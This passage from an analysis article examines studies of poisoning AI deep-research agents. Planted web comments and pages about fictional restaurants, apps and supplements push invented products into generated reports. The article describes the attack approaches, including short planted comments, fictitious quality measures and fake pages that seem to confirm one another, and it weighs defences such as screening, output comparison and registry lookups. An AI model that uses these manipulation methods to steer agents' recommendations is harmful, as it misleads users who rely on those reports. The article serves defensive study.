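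Triedman told Indicator that an attacker's test costs two cents per run. If a screening call costs about as much as an average call by the agent, checking every page would add a little over one cent. Commercial agents retrieve more pages and use more expensive models, so they would pay more, but an operator that already pays for dozens of calls per report might accept 10% more.

The larger uncertainty is accuracy, which the study didn't measure. The language-model screen tested against CorruptRAG caught only 10% of the planted texts, which suggests that fluent claims are hard to recognise. But an advertisement for an unknown product may be easier to spot than a false correction of a fact. The researchers also considered training a small classifier, but nobody has a labelled collection of planted and honest comments to train it on. The classifier would always lag behind new attacks, and it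 would discard some honest comments because people often name a product they like.

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang explained that people really do recommend restaurants to one another, and that a moderator can't ban a comment just because it might mislead an AI system. A moderator may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the writer has eaten at the restaurant or owns it.

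### Comparing a poisoned report with a clean one

For the output test, the researchers compared each report that mentioned the fictional product with the clean report for the same question. They measured similarity with embeddings and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words in context. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on the same topic with one another.

| Agent | Poisoned report and its clean version | Two clean reports on one topic |
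|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

These are the embedding similarities, and BERTScore gave the same ordering with smaller differences. The researchers conclude that output filtering is ineffective, because a poisoned report looks at least as normal as a clean one.

The comparison is too easy to support that conclusion. A poisoned report and its clean version answer the same question, while the baseline pairs answer different questions on one topic. Two answers to the same question should resemble each other more, whether or not one contains a planted product. The right baseline, which the study doesn't report, is two clean reports for the same question from separate runs. If those were typically more alike than a clean report and a poisoned one, the measure might detect poisoning.

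An operator also has no clean report to compare with. It could generate one by running the agent again without user-generated pages. Comparing the two lists of recommendations would then work better than computing a similarity score for the full reports, because one extra name is obvious in a list of five restaurants but barely changes the score for a 500-word report.

### Output checks that the study left out

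Zhang and colleagues tested whether the whole report looked unusual. They didn't break it into claims, trace each recommendation to its sources, or check whether the recommended product exists. Their results therefore show that similarity scores don't work as an output filter, but they don't show that output filtering as a whole fails.

A groundedness check wouldn't have helped in the published examples, because the cited page does recommend Sol Azteca. A check on who made the recommendation might have helped, because it could flag any restaurant that only one anonymous comment supports. The report could then leave the restaurant out or name the comment as the source. With three edited pages, the product might seem to have three supporters, so the check would also have to consider whether they were independent.

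Looking up the product is another quick test. A register of Austin restaurants should have no entry for Sol Azteca, and an app store should have none for SilverPath, the invented dating app. The lookup has to match the city as well as the name, because a restaurant elsewhere may share the name. It would probably catch nearly all the products in this study, but only because the researchers used fictional ones to avoid harming anyone. A real advertiser would promote a restaurant or supplement that exists, and a fraudster can put a working app in a store. The check is better suited to the fake compound in the supplement questions, because a recognised drug reference should have no entry for it.

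The experiment also provides little evidence about false telephone numbers. Two of the 16 original questions are requests for a customer service number, one for Amazon and one for Xfinity. But the researchers told the model that wrote the planted texts not to impersonate companies or customer support, so the comments promoted invented services such as "CancelEase". Checking a number against the company's contact page would expose a false one without having to judge style.

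*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to leave such checks to the agent. The researchers gave ten newer agents 120 shopping questions and about 72,000 real web pages, mixed with 770 pages about fake brands. The fake pages came in three forms: a bare claim, a claim inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and a claim with ratings, certificates and user feedback that seemed to confirm it. The agents could search, open pages and search again before answering.

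Bi and colleagues recorded whether an agent that had accepted a fake brand then looked for independent evidence, and whether it dropped the brand afterwards. Instructions to be cautious made agents check more often, but the checks rarely led to a correction. Pages that haven't been poisoned presumably don't mention an invented brand, so an agent that searches finds nothing to contradict it and has to treat the lack of evidence as a warning. A fixed rule can do this more reliably, for example by removing any product that has no entry in a trusted catalogue.

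The agents also became worse at recognising bad evidence when the fake pages seemed to confirm one another, which is a concern for any output check that counts supporting pages.

### Commercial systems and later tests

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products because the searches happen on the companies' servers. Instead, they gave both products the 176 questions and counted how often each cited user-generated pages. Gemini Deep Research did so in 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%), and OpenAI Deep Research in 3 of 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 questions.

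OpenAI's low figure suggests that a product can be useful while citing very few public comments, but it doesn't prove that the product is safe, because an agent may take a name from a Reddit thread and then cite something else. Gemini's higher figure shows an opportunity for an attacker, but it isn't a success rate, because Gemini might still reject a planted comment. 404 Media describes the research as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the experiments manipulated only the three open systems.

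No independent team seems to have repeated the attack. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of search and research agents and found none that tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. Bi and colleagues describe an informal example from March 2026, when a Chinese television programme invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 for a consumer investigation and posted fake reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. That campaign used many pages, so it doesn't show what one comment would do.

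Luo and colleagues also ran 3,520 simulated research sessions, and their results make the Cornell Tech attack look less dependable. Ordinary GEO text and planted instructions had almost no effect. A page that introduced a fictitious measure of quality did work. The agent used that measure to compare products and ranked the attacker's product first in 16% to 28% of reports.

Part of the difference comes from what the two teams counted, since coming first in a report is much harder than being named anywhere in it. The two tests also used different set-ups, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an operator shouldn't assume that 13 words will get a product into a third of the reports from a current system.

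The researchers also didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation. Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove a human is behind them. It didn't say how many planted comments it catches or how quickly. The moderators of a biohacking subreddit had recently banned discussion of peptides because companies were flooding it with disguised promotion. One of them described a post that appeared to come from a patient worried about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. The writer added a link to the app only after people had replied, so a moderator who approved the original version would have seen nothing to remove.
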